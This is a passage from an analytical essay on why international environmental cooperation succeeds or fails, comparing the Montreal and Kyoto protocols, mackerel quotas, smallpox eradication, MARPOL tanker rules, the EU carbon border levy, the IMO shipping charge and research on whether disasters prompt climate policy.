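On climate, the United States and Europe swapped the positions they had taken on ozone. Britain and Germany became leading supporters of Kyoto, whose limits were unusually easy for them to meet. In 1997 German emissions were already 10% below their 1990 level, mainly because East German industry had collapsed, and British emissions were 5% below. When the European Union divided up its target, Germany accepted a cut of 21% and Britain one of 12.5%. By 2003 Britain had met its share and Germany nearly had. American emissions,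 meanwhile, were rising. Europeans had been the sceptics on ozone, so it is hard to explain the reversal by saying that they took scientific warnings more seriously.

American producers had less to lose from a CFC treaty than European ones. The 1978 aerosol ban had already shrunk their market and given them a reason to look for substitutes. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed an international freeze on emissions. CFCs were not especially profitable, and DuPont probably expected to do better than its foreign rivals at selling the replacements. It also wanted as many countries as possible to join, so that competitors could not move production to countries outside the treaty.

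The companies still opposed deep cuts. In Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, Stephen Andersen, who worked on ozone at the EPA, recalls that companies fought the treaty until the signing and thought they had blocked it. At an event he had organised in Montreal about alternatives to CFCs, company representatives disclosed so few that "it was almost a joke". After the signing, they looked again and found many more than they had expected.

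Cheap substitutes were partly a result of the treaty. Once governments had promised to cut CFCs, a company that developed a replacement could count on customers for it. Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, describes how a panel of experts who knew the industries well then advised governments on which uses of CFCs they could end. Each new substitute allowed governments to make a further cut, which gave companies a reason to look for more substitutes. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out several CFCs entirely. By then ICI, too, had seen a commercial opportunity in the replacements.

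This weakens the claim that the remedy was cheap from the start, but fossil fuels are still a different case. The companies that made the old chemicals for refrigerators and spray cans were well placed to supply the replacements. An oil company has no comparable advantage in making solar panels. In terms of distributive conflict, many companies that stood to lose from the Montreal Protocol could also hope to gain from it.

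### Payments and the trade ban

Poorer countries had less reason to join. They used few CFCs but expected to need more refrigerators. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had been responsible for over 90% of CFCs. Skin cancer from ozone loss mainly threatens people with light skin, so many poorer countries also expected a smaller health benefit.

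The treaty let developing countries increase their use of CFCs up to a set level for ten years, then required them to halve it over the next ten. In 1990 rich members also agreed to pay the "incremental costs", meaning whatever extra poorer members had to spend to comply. By 2009 the rich members had contributed over $2.5 billion.

The treaty also banned members from trading with non-members in CFCs and in products that contained them, such as refrigerators. India had planned to expand its CFC production and at first stayed out. It joined in 1992, when it had been promised payments and could see its export market shrinking.

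Barrett argues that the trade ban turned a prisoners' dilemma into a coordination game, in which each country wants to cooperate if enough others do. Suppose ten countries are considering a treaty, and membership costs each $20 million more than it gains from its own cuts. Without a trade ban, each country is $20 million better off staying out, whatever the others do.

Now suppose members and non-members stop trading with each other, and each lost trading partner costs a country $10 million. If five others have joined, a country loses $50 million by staying out. Joining would cost it $60 million, the original $20 million plus $40 million in lost trade with the four remaining outsiders, so it stays out. If six have joined, staying out costs $60 million and joining costs $50 million, so it joins, which gives the rest even more reason to follow.

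Payments make this tipping point easier to reach. If rich members cover the $20 million, a country will join once five others have. But the trade ban gives no country a reason to join first, because the first to join would lose trade with all nine others. The treaty needs some members that would gain enough from cutting CFCs to join anyway, as the EPA's figures suggest the United States would.

Members never had to impose the ban on trade with non-members. Barrett thinks the threat was credible because members feared that CFC production would move to those countries, and cutting off trade would help to prevent that.

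Kyoto had nothing comparable. A country that exceeded its limit was supposed to make up the excess, plus 30%, in the next period. But the rule was not legally binding, and a country could escape it by refusing a new limit or by demanding a generous one.

Adding Montreal's trade ban to Kyoto would have been difficult. The ozone negotiators had also intended to ban goods made with CFCs, even if the finished goods contained none, but they dropped the idea when experts found it impractical. Most of industry's carbon dioxide is released in making goods rather than contained in them, so a similar climate measure would have had to start with the kind of ban the negotiators abandoned. Nordhaus's climate club avoids this difficulty by putting one tariff on all imports from non-members, though that makes it a much broader threat.

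According to Barrett, the Montreal Protocol has done more to slow warming than Kyoto aimed to do, because CFCs are also greenhouse gases. Its members cut CFCs without having to agree about climate change.

### Whether countries would have cut CFCs anyway

The payments and the trade ban would matter less if countries had been willing to cut CFCs without them. In *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, Murdoch and Sandler (1997) tested this with data on CFC cuts in the late 1980s and found the cuts consistent with each country doing what was best for itself, given what the others did. Cuts rose almost linearly with countries' income, as one would expect if each country was buying as much protection as it wanted and could afford. An earlier working paper, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer* (Sandler and Murdoch, 1994), had suggested that the treaty "may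 be more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation".

Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, found that many of the emission figures were estimates rather than government reports. The estimation method seems to have created a false link between income and emission cuts. When Wagner repeated the test with figures that countries had reported to the UN Environment Programme, the straight-line relationship no longer held.

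Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that governments at the time would have relied on the figures used in the original study. They added that stockpiles could distort the UN figures, because large producers probably built up stocks of CFCs before switching to substitutes. The stockpile point is fair. But governments' beliefs about each other's emissions are not evidence of how much each actually cut, so the 1997 result is weaker evidence than it first appeared.

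Other tests have not settled the matter. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared expected emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty did more than record what countries would have done anyway. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why cooperate*, studied countries' decisions on whether to ratify and rejected free riding as a motive. That result fits both voluntary action and Barrett's account, in which the trade ban made free riding unattractive.

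Even if Murdoch and Sandler were right about the late 1980s, their finding covers only the first cuts, which were the easiest. Some governments may also have acted early because they expected the treaty to require cuts soon. The finding does little to explain the later phase-out or why India joined.

Sunstein argues that the United States and other important countries gained from acting alone, so ozone depletion was not a standard prisoners' dilemma. His argument depends heavily on the EPA's very large estimate of the benefits. Figures based on the Canadian study show worldwide benefits of about $4.80 for every dollar spent. At that ratio, assuming benefits are proportional to cuts, a country would gain by acting alone only if it received more than about a fifth of the world's benefits. The United States might have received that much, but most countries could not have.

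The EPA's projections also show why the United States needed other countries to act. The agency expected the ozone layer to be 50% thinner by 2100 without controls, 49% thinner if only the United States acted, and 1.2% thinner under the treaty. American cuts alone would have given the layer some decades of protection, but developing countries' growing use of CFCs would eventually have cancelled nearly all of the benefit. These countries had the least to gain from cutting on their own, and the payments and the trade ban probably mattered most to them.

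## Other cases in which clear harm, low cost and penalties came apart

Ozone depletion was easier to picture than global warming and cheaper to stop, so we cannot tell from the ozone and climate treaties which difference mattered more. The mackerel fishery of the north-east Atlantic helps to separate the effect of clear harm from that of low cost. Scientists estimate the stock every year, only a few governments control most of the catch, and all of them lose if the stock collapses. If clear harm were enough to produce restraint, these governments should have limited their catch.

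### Mackerel

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) advises governments each autumn on how much mackerel their fleets can safely catch the following year. No agreement covers all of these governments, so they set their own quotas. ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025) calculates that catches have exceeded the advice by an average of 39% since 2010.

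| Year | Advised maximum (tonnes) | Sum of declared quotas | Catch | Catch above advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,011,000 | 1,392,000 | 1,402,000 | 39% |
| 2018 | 551,000 | 998,000 | 1,024,000 | 86% |
| 2022 | 795,000 | 1,188,000 | 1,047,000 | 32% |
| 2024 | 739,000 | 991,000 | 898,000 | 21% |
| 2025 | 577,000 | 761,000 | 755,000 (forecast) | 31% |

Over the same period the spawning stock fell from nearly 13 million tonnes to about 3 million, according to Lecourrier.vn's *Maquereau : les scientifiques recommandent une baisse des captures de 11% dans l'Atlantique* (2026). In 2025 the stock was below the level at which ICES begins to doubt that it can replenish itself.

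A country that overfishes, like a household that keeps a leaking septic tank, bears only part of the harm it causes. Suppose an extra tonne of mackerel earns a fleet $1,000 but reduces the total value of all countries' future catches by $3,000. A country with a fifth of the fishery bears $600 of that loss, so it gains $400 by catching the fish, while the countries together lose $2,000. Only a country with more than a third of the fishery would lose money by catching the extra tonne, and no country has that much.

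The governments also disagree about how to divide the catch. As the sea warmed, mackerel moved north into Icelandic waters, where they had been almost unknown. Iceland caught 363 tonnes in 2005 and more than 112,000 in 2008. The Faroe Islands' catch rose from 14,000 tonnes in 2009 to 122,000 in 2011. The countries that had fished mackerel for longer did not cut their own quotas enough to make room for the newcomers. A large catch can also strengthen a country's later claim to a large share. FiskerForum quotes a leader of the EU fishing industry's association complaining that a recent deal "effectively rewards" countries that had set inflated quotas.

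Before that deal, ICES had advised a catch of no more than 174,357 tonnes in 2026, 77% below the expected catch for 2025. In December 2025 Britain, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands instead set a limit of 299,010 tonnes. The UK government's *Agreed record of fisheries consultations* shows that they allotted themselves 79% of it. The European Commission said the deal threatened the stock's long-term survival (*European Commission warns of 'irreversible damage'*, 2025). The EU was following ICES's advice at that point, but within months it had adopted the higher limit too. *No let-up in mackerel management logjam* (Quentin, 2026) describes a letter in which the Commission explained that this was "to ensure a level playing field". The coastal states' quotas then added up to about 108% of the limit.

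The EU's decision is a clear case of reciprocity, which Aklin and Mildenberger had trouble finding in climate policy. When a fleet fishes less, its rivals catch the fish and sell them in the same markets, so the fleet's owners have an obvious complaint to take to their government.

The other fishing states did penalize Russia, which had set itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes on top of theirs. Quentin (2026), in *NEAFC applies restrictions to Russia's mackerel fishing*, reports that they agreed in June 2026 to limit Russia's catch in international waters to 1,495 tonnes. They would deny fuel and at-sea fish transfers to Russian vessels that exceeded the limit, and the EU, Britain and Iceland would close their ports to the excess catch. The measures were due to take effect in late August, too late for that year's fishing to show much about their effect. An earlier market penalty had little visible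 effect. The fishery lost its Marine Stewardship Council certificate of sustainability in 2019, according to World Fishing, but catches remained above the advice in each of the next five years.

Some of the science was in dispute. The Pelagic Advisory Council (2026), which advises the EU on these fisheries, objected that an ICES drafting group had overruled the expert working group on how to forecast the number of young fish. In September 2026 ICES doubled its advice for the following year to 352,938 tonnes, largely because there were twice as many fish over two years old as expected. The chair of a Scottish industry group told Strong (2026), in *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*, that the improvement vindicated the higher limit for 2026, but those fish had hatched before anyone set that limit. The doubled advice was still 11% below the expected catch for 2026, which implies a catch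 of about 397,000 tonnes that year, more than twice what ICES had advised.

Impatience explains some of the decade and a half of overfishing, which a dispute over one forecast cannot explain alone. ICES's *Technical service regarding the impacts of different rebuilding Harvest Control Rules* contains a request from five of the governments, which wanted to allow some fishing for social and economic reasons even if the stock fell below safe limits. The short-term benefit of restraint was also modest. ICES estimated a 50% chance that the stock would still be below its danger level in 2027 if fleets followed the advice, 57% if they caught 299,010 tonnes and 39% if they caught nothing. The stock was clearly in trouble, but no government could expect that cutting its own catch would change the next year's odds much.

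### Smallpox and oil tankers

Smallpox was at least as visible as the decline of a fish stock, and countries did cooperate to get rid of it. Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), explains this largely by what each country gained once the others had eliminated the disease. Even a country without smallpox had to keep vaccinating its people, because a traveller could bring the virus back. It could stop only when the disease had disappeared everywhere.

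Suppose ten countries each spend $10 million a year on vaccination, and eliminating the disease at home would cost each country $30 million. Once nine have done so, the tenth can recover its $30 million in three years because vaccination can then end everywhere, which also saves the other nine a total of $90 million a year. If the tenth country is too poor to pay, the others should be willing to pay for it. The last country with smallpox therefore gains by eliminating it, unlike the last household with a leaking septic tank, which gains by not repairing it.

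The World Health Organization (WHO) began its intensified campaign against smallpox in 1967, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The campaign cost about $300 million, roughly a third of it from abroad, and afterwards rich countries alone saved more than that every year. But the WHO had trouble raising the money, since a rich country would benefit whether or not it contributed. Vaccination that only keeps a disease in check doesn't bring the benefits of eradication. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* therefore uses the theory of environmental treaties to study when countries will cooperate on this kind of vaccination.

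Barrett's other example, oil pollution from tankers, better illustrates how harm can be clear while enforcement is weak. Tankers used to fill their empty cargo tanks with seawater for stability and pump the oily water out before loading again. A 1954 treaty limited these discharges. Oil on beaches was easy to see, but inspectors could rarely catch ships discharging it on the open sea, and many crews ignored the limits.

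The International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL), adopted in 1973 and revised in 1978, also required large new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and many older ones to have either these or a system for washing their tanks with crude oil. Inspectors could check the equipment in port and detain a ship that lacked it. In *Regime Design Matters*, Ronald Mitchell (1994) found that nearly all tankers complied with the equipment rules, although separate ballast tanks were expensive and brought their owners no direct benefit.

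The harm was visible under both treaties, so it cannot explain the difference between them. The equipment rules worked because a tanker earns money only by entering ports. An owner can trade elsewhere if the ports that turn away ships without the equipment handle a tenth of the world's oil, but has to comply if they handle most of it. Each additional country that enforces the standard gives owners more reason to build tankers that meet it, and once most tankers do, a country loses little trade by joining.

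### Whether enforcement matters in treaties generally

Barrett chose smallpox and MARPOL partly because they had worked. Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022) took a much wider sample in *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects*. They searched 11 databases and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effect, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 had enough detail for the team to combine their results. Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* puts the number of treaties analysed at 53.

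Poirier and Hoffman's review, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, found that treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, but it found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Within those five fields, enforcement provisions, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were the only design feature associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without formal enforcement, perhaps because a country that breaks a trade deal can expect its partners to withdraw the benefits.

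This supports the emphasis on penalties, but less strongly than it first appears. The researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, so a tiny effect in a large dataset can score higher than a large effect in a small one. None of the evidence came from experiments, because nobody could randomly assign treaties to countries, as Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues (2016) explained in *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* when planning the review. Governments choose which treaties to sign, and they may accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply.

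The timing of treaties' effects is another reason to doubt that legal penalties explain them. Studies that measured a treaty's effect from signing found the largest improvements, while those that measured it from entry into force found none. If penalties were the main cause, the larger improvements should have come after entry into force. Governments might have changed their behaviour early because they knew penalties were coming, but the researchers think the attention and contact that negotiations bring may matter more than the law.

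### Cheap cuts and costly cuts in climate policy

Climate policy itself allows a comparison between industries, because some ways of cutting emissions have become cheap while others remain expensive. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whatever its source, so differences between industries cannot be due to how clear the harm is.

The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) estimates that electricity from new solar farms cost 4.3 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, 90% less than in 2010. Electricity from new onshore wind farms cost 3.4 cents, down 70%, and the cost of large battery systems fell 93%. About nine-tenths of the renewable capacity added in 2024 produced power more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant would have.

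Countries added about 450 gigawatts of solar capacity and 110 gigawatts of wind capacity that year. China, which has never accepted a binding international limit on its emissions, installed more than half of each. It wanted the electricity and the factories that make the panels, so it did not need assurance that other countries would do their share.

Yet global emissions have kept rising. Cheap solar power can supply new demand without closing existing plants. The owner of an old coal plant has already paid for it and needs to cover only fuel and upkeep. If these come to $30 per megawatt-hour, a new solar farm that needs $43 will not replace it. The plant emits about a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so a carbon price above $13 a tonne would make the solar farm cheaper. That is much less than most estimates of the damage, but several times the $1.70 that Nordhaus and Brunnermeier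 reported as the world average in 2019.

Other cuts are further from paying for themselves. Making steel without coal, capturing the carbon dioxide from cement works, and running ships and aircraft on clean fuels generally cost much more than the usual methods. A solar-powered grid also needs a lot of storage or backup to do without fossil fuels entirely. Countries have been much quicker to make the cuts that benefit them than the ones that don't, as the free-riding explanation predicts.

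However, solar power is cheap partly because of policy. Germany began paying generous rates for solar electricity in 2000, when it was very expensive, and China later supported the manufacturers. German households paid much of the early cost of learning to make panels cheaply, and the rest of the world got cheaper panels. A government concerned only with its own share of the climate benefit would have had little reason to do this, although Germany also hoped to build an export industry.

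### The EU's border levy

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism is the nearest thing in practice to the penalties in Nordhaus's simulated clubs. It covers steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Importers had to report the emissions from making these goods from October 2023, and became liable for a charge on those emissions in January 2026. Under rules the EU adopted in 2025, they start buying the certificates for 2026 imports in February 2027.

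Suppose making a tonne of foreign steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide and the EU's carbon price is €75 a tonne. With the levy fully in force, the importer would owe €150. If the exporting country had already charged its steelmaker €75 a tonne for the carbon, the importer would owe nothing. The steel would cost the same in Europe either way, but in the second case the exporting country's treasury would get the money. Even a government with no interest in the climate would therefore have a reason to charge for the carbon emitted in making goods for export to Europe.

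Several governments have moved in that direction. Turkey, which sells a lot of steel and cement to the EU, passed a law in July 2025 to create a carbon market. China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium the same year, and India has been building one. These decisions came after the EU announced the levy, but China had planned to extend its market anyway, and a government can create a carbon market with a price close to zero. Other countries resisted. Russia challenged the levy at the World Trade Organization, and the EU promised the United States in August 2025 to consider more flexible treatment.

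The levy has also been too small so far for a proper test. The EU is phasing it in as it withdraws free permits from its own producers, so a foreign steelmaker whose emissions match the EU's benchmark is charged for only 2.5% of them in 2026, a share due to reach 100% in 2034. Even then, the levy will not cover most emissions in countries that sell little steel or cement to Europe, which is why Nordhaus preferred a tariff on all goods.

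### The shipping charge

Ships produce nearly 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In April 2025 members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, approved a draft Net-Zero Framework to put a price on some of these emissions. The draft set two levels of target for emissions per unit of fuel energy. Ships that missed the targets would have had to buy "remedial units", at a price that depended on how far they fell short. The money was to help developing countries clean up their shipping.

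The framework would have become part of MARPOL, whose members apply its rules to every ship that enters their ports, whatever flag it flies. A country would have gained little by staying out, because its ships would still have had to comply to trade. In principle, shipping had a way to limit free riding that the Paris Agreement lacks.

Governments never brought the charge into force. The United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that supported it (ABC News, *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions*, 2026), and in October 2025 governments approved a Saudi motion to postpone adoption for a year. They met again in London and put off the decision once more on 4 December 2026. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said that forcing a vote at the expense of unity could make the rules harder to carry out later (Gao, *Global shipping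 emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026).

The delegates did approve an outline for a new text that is weaker than the framework. It starts with one level of target instead of two and leaves the size of the cuts open. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes an option for shipping companies to invest in clean-shipping projects instead of paying into a fund. Companies could earn a return on those investments, so they might profit from missing their targets. Negotiations on the text resume in April 2027. The rules could enter into force in 2029 at the earliest, with 2030 as the first year of compliance.

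Most parties still supported the framework, including the EU, China, Brazil and many small island states. Most of the opposition came from oil producers. The United States proposed a voluntary reward scheme in which liquefied natural gas would count as an eligible alternative fuel, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026). The dispute looks like the distributive conflict that Colgan, Green and Hale describe, but free riding may have contributed, because a country that expects to have to obey a rule once it is adopted can avoid the cost only by blocking it.

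Penalties here were aimed at the countries that wanted to act, the opposite of how they work in Nordhaus's club. A country with a very large market threatened those countries, and could do so before they had any charge to enforce.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Clarity of harm | Cost of action | Penalty for staying out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mackerel | High, though forecasts were in dispute | High for fishing fleets | Weak before 2026 | Catches averaged 39% above advice |
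| Smallpox | High | Very low beside the benefit | None, but an infected country had to keep vaccinating | Eradication |
| Tanker discharges, 1954 treaty | High | Moderate | Almost none in practice | Frequent violations |
| Tanker equipment, MARPOL | High | Moderate | Detention or exclusion from ports | Nearly all tankers complied |
| Ozone | Easy to picture, but the cause of the ozone hole was unproven at signing | Low beside the benefit | Trade ban | Near-complete phase-out |
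| Kyoto Protocol | Cause fairly clear, size disputed | High | None that mattered | Modest limits, and the United States stayed out |
| New solar and wind power | As for other emissions | Low, often negative | None | Rapid growth |
| Goods under the EU levy | As for other emissions | High for steel and cement | Small but rising | Some new carbon markets, cause uncertain |
| Shipping charge | As for other emissions | High | Exclusion from ports, once adopted | Not adopted |

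The two tanker treaties are the most informative pair because they dealt with the same pollution and differed mainly in whether anyone could enforce the rules. Solar power and shipping are also a useful pair because they involve the same harm per tonne but different costs. Comparisons between unlike problems, such as mackerel and smallpox, are weaker because too much else differs.

The choice of cases could still mislead. The WHO also launched a campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955, but gave up the worldwide goal in 1969. Malaria was clearly harmful, and eradicating it would have brought the same kind of lasting saving, but mosquitoes became resistant to insecticide and the work proved much harder than planned. If the table included malaria instead of smallpox, cooperation would seem to depend less on incentives and more on having a technology that works.

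The cost column has a similar problem, because researchers usually learn what a remedy costs after governments have tried it. CFC substitutes and solar panels both looked expensive before policy created a market for them. Some other remedies may still look too expensive only because no government has created a market for them.

The selection of cases is also biased against the unclear-harm explanation, because it includes only problems that were clear enough for governments to act, or at least negotiate. Dangers that nobody recognised in time, or that seemed too doubtful to discuss, produced no treaty and so are missing from the table. The cases can show that clear harm is often not enough, but they are a poor guide to how often unclear harm prevents governments from starting at all.

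## Whether visible disasters lead to stronger climate policy

Floods, storms and heatwaves make the harm from warming visible in some places sooner than in others. Where they strike in a given year has little to do with politics, so researchers can compare places that have just had a disaster with places that have not. If unclear harm is the main obstacle to climate policy, the places that were hit should strengthen their policies.

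### Laws and carbon prices

In *Extreme weather and climate policy*, Rowan (2022) tested whether temperature shocks and natural disasters affected national, international and subnational policies between 1990 and 2018. He found that neither led to reforms that cut emissions. He looked for reforms in the three years after each event, according to *Extreme weather events do not lead to policy change* (2022), a summary from his university.

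Rowan described his measures of climate policy in an interview with Grossmann (2023), *Don't expect extreme weather to spur climate policy change*. He began with the number of climate laws each country passed. When he found no effect on that number, he added other measures, for a total of 10 or 11. They included the ratification of climate treaties, the provision of climate finance and the effective carbon price, which is a country's carbon tax multiplied by the share of emissions it covers, so a $50 tax on a fifth of emissions counts as $10. He found no consistent effect on any of them.

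Rowan's results make it unlikely that disasters regularly transform climate policy, but they are weaker evidence against a modest effect. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of passing a climate law in any year, and researchers have 200 disaster years to study. If disasters make no difference, the expected number of laws is 40, but chance could easily produce anything from 29 to 51. If disasters raised the chance to 25%, the expected number would be 50, still within that range, so a study of this size could miss an effect that made new laws a quarter more likely.

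Disasters may lead to stronger climate policy in strong democracies. The political scientist Lauri Peterson studied 58 countries between 2008 and 2017 and found little sign of a general response to extreme weather, but highly democratic countries became more ambitious for a short time afterwards (*Do Extreme Weather Events Change Climate Policy?*, The MIT Press Reader, 2021). Peterson's explanation is that democratic governments have to answer to the people disasters hurt.

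Rowan also found no difference between democracies and autocracies, or between rich and poor countries. The two studies measured policy differently. Peterson used scores that experts from non-governmental organisations gave each country's climate policy, and an expert may give a government credit for what its ministers promise after a flood. That would explain why the effect faded quickly, since a law normally stays in force after public attention moves on.

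### Parties and voters

Politicians usually have to take up an issue before a disaster can change the law. Stoetzer, Klüver and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Weather Events Do Not Increase Political Parties’ Environmental Attention*, used software to classify more than 260,000 press releases from European parties. The releases came from 68 parties in nine countries between 2010 and 2020, and the team studied only weather that had killed people (Valentim 2025, *Do politicians pay more attention to climate change*). Green parties paid more attention to the environment after such events, but only for about a week. Other parties did not react, whether in government or opposition.

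The parties did talk about the disasters, but as matters of emergency relief and recovery. The researchers found no later rise in attention, which suggests that politicians weren't just holding back out of respect for the dead. Free riding between states can't easily explain the silence, because a press release takes little effort and doesn't commit anyone to cutting emissions. Valentim suspects that politicians underestimate public support for climate policy, or fear that mentioning its costs would divide voters.

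*Disaster can sway votes but won't deliver climate action, study shows* (Darnell) describes a 2026 study in which Omid Ghasemi, Matteo Malavasi and Ben Newell compared Australian postcodes between 2013 and 2022. Support for Labor and the Greens, the parties with stronger climate policies, rose slightly when a disaster came shortly before a federal election. The effect was largest for disasters within a month of voting and disappeared after about four months. Households in affected postcodes were no more likely to install solar panels in the following months, apart from a trivial rise after seven to 12 months.

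The timing makes it doubtful that the extra votes were about the climate. In a survey of more than 8,000 people, belief in human-caused warming was stronger among those whose area had suffered a disaster four to 12 months earlier, but not among those whose area had suffered one in the past three months. Votes therefore shifted before beliefs did. A conservative coalition was in office before the elections of 2016, 2019 and 2022, so some voters may have been punishing the government for its handling of the disaster.

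*Disaster Relief Over Climate Action*, by Hilbig and Riaz, uses election results and more than 600,000 survey responses to study the 2021 floods in Germany. They concluded that exposure to disasters alone may not lead societies to confront climate change.

Two American studies are more encouraging. *Climate Related Natural Disasters and Voting Behaviour* (2022) compares senators' votes on environmental bills over 44 years with estimated disaster losses in their states, and finds that support rose after losses. Liao and Ruiz Junco (2021), in *Extreme Weather and the Politics of Climate Change*, studied elections as well as online donations to the Democratic Party during hot weeks, and found that extreme weather may moderately hurt incumbents with anti-environmental records. These results are compatible with Rowan's, because a disaster that strikes three states can influence six of 100 senators,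 which will seldom be enough to pass a law.

Even when a disaster gets heavy news coverage, most voters in the affected region may also not suffer much themselves. *How Much do People Care about Climate Natural Disasters?* (2026) uses data on more than two million people in 93 countries over three decades and finds that natural disasters in a region barely affected the typical resident's happiness or satisfaction with life.

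### European storms and Chinese provinces

Disasters might even slow climate policy down. *The Impact of Climate Disasters on Climate Action* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2025) studied a series of storms that struck western Europe within 35 days in early 1990. It compared Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, where the number of weather disasters that year was more than four standard deviations above each country's own average, with 12 other countries in the region. By the paper's count, the comparison group began passing laws to cut emissions in 1990, while the four hard-hit countries passed none until 1997. Over the decade, the hard-hit countries had on average 0.3 fewer laws each, a gap as large as the average number of laws per country.

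The same economists offer an explanation in *Defocusing disasters?* (2026), a working paper from the London School of Economics. In their model, a disaster makes people expect more damage in future, so they value emissions cuts more. But it also destroys output and requires spending on rebuilding, which makes money for emissions cuts harder to find. Suppose a storm leads voters to value emissions cuts 10% more highly. The government will do more about emissions if the storm makes each euro 5% more valuable for other uses, but less if it makes each euro 20% more valuable. The worst disasters can therefore lead to the least action on emissions, even though they cause the most concern.

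Luxembourg fits this pattern. The storms cost it about 3% of a year's output, and the share of its people seriously concerned about global warming rose by 30% between 1989 and 1991. Yet it was the only country in the sample that did not pass climate laws more often in the following two decades than in the 1980s.

However, the evidence is thin. A gap of 0.3 laws in each of four countries adds up to little more than one law. The count also seems to miss important policies, since Finland's carbon tax dates from January 1990, just before the storms, and Denmark's from 1992. When Galanis and colleagues lowered the threshold to three standard deviations, the effect changed sign and was no longer significant. Damage in the four countries was just under 1% of output in 1990, which seems too little to keep rich governments from legislating for seven years. The economists call the storms an illustration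 of their model, not a definitive test.

The clearest evidence that disasters lead to stronger climate policy comes from China. *From shocks to actions* used a language model to find the climate-related documents among about 4.5 million government documents from 1980 to 2024. It then scored how closely each one matched a list of measures based on IPCC categories. A province's scores rose in years when it had a disaster, by almost the same amount for cutting emissions (0.104 on the study's index) as for adapting to warming (0.111). Disasters in later years did not predict current scores, so the link is unlikely to come from a trend already under way.

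A high score shows that officials wrote about a subject, not that emissions fell. China's national leaders increasingly link extreme weather to climate change, but Bland, of the Asia Society, says they emphasize preparedness, adaptation and resilience. If the provincial documents did lead to deep emissions cuts, the free-rider theory would have trouble explaining them, because a province receives even less of the benefit from its own cuts than China does. But a province, unlike a country, has a government above it that can give it orders.

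### Blaming the weather on emissions

People can see a flood without blaming it on emissions, so the unclear-harm explanation could still hold even when disasters are visible. In *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world*, Cologna, Meiler and colleagues (2025) asked 71,922 people in 68 countries how much climate change had worsened droughts, heatwaves, wildfires, heavy rain, floods and storms in their country. The average answer was 3.8 on a scale from one to five, so most people already link these disasters to climate change.

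People who blamed climate change more for extreme weather also supported climate policies more. For five of the seven types of extreme weather studied, support was not detectably different in countries where more people were exposed. Support was higher in countries with more exposure to wildfires and lower in those with more exposure to heavy rain, but neither link remained after the researchers adjusted for a country's land area and its people's beliefs about climate change.

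The survey only partly supports the idea that disasters increase support for climate policy when people blame them on climate change. Exposure to heatwaves and tropical cyclones was more strongly linked to policy support among people who blamed climate change, but for droughts, floods and wildfires the link was stronger among people who did not. Cologna and colleagues also point out that supporting climate policy may lead people to blame the weather on warming, rather than the reverse. Their exposure data covered whole countries over several decades, so they could not tell whether a respondent had ever lived through a flood.

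The survey also asked about five particular policies.

| Policy | Support very much | Support moderately | Do not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting forests and land | 82% | 15% | 3% |
| More sustainable energy | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| More public transport | 64% | 30% | 6% |
| Higher carbon taxes on fossil fuels | 29% | 41% | 30% |
| Higher taxes on carbon-intensive foods | 22% | 38% | 40% |

Support is much weaker for the two policies that would visibly raise people's bills. A respondent who blames last summer's heatwave on emissions may want more wind farms but oppose a petrol tax.

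People who suffer from the effects of warming may protect themselves in ways that add to emissions. In his interview with Grossmann, the geographer Peter Howe described a study of Californians who lost power in 2019, when utilities shut off the electricity to avoid starting wildfires. Compared with similar people who kept their power, those who lost it were more likely to plan to buy a petrol generator, less likely to plan to buy an electric car, and no more willing to pay for emissions cuts.

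### Flood defences and emissions cuts

A household keeps all the benefit of its own generator, and a country keeps nearly all the benefit of its own flood defences. Most of the benefit of cutting emissions, whether through a household's electric car or a country's climate policy, goes to others. The free-riding explanation therefore predicts that a country that has just suffered a flood will spend money on protection rather than on cutting emissions.

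Suppose $10 million spent on flood walls prevents $20 million of damage at home, while $10 million spent on emissions cuts prevents $20 million of damage worldwide. A country that bears 1% of the world's damage avoids $20 million in damage by building the walls and $200,000 by cutting emissions. If a flood persuades its government that the damage will be twice as bad as it expected, those figures rise to $40 million and $400,000. The government then has a much stronger reason to build walls, but the emissions cuts would still cost it $10 million for a $400,000 benefit.

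Nordhaus's formula predicts some response, because a country that doubles its estimate of the damage should double its carbon price. But if the social cost of carbon starts at $25 a tonne, a country that bears 1% of the damage would raise its price from 25 cents to 50 cents, which is too small a change for studies like Rowan's to detect.

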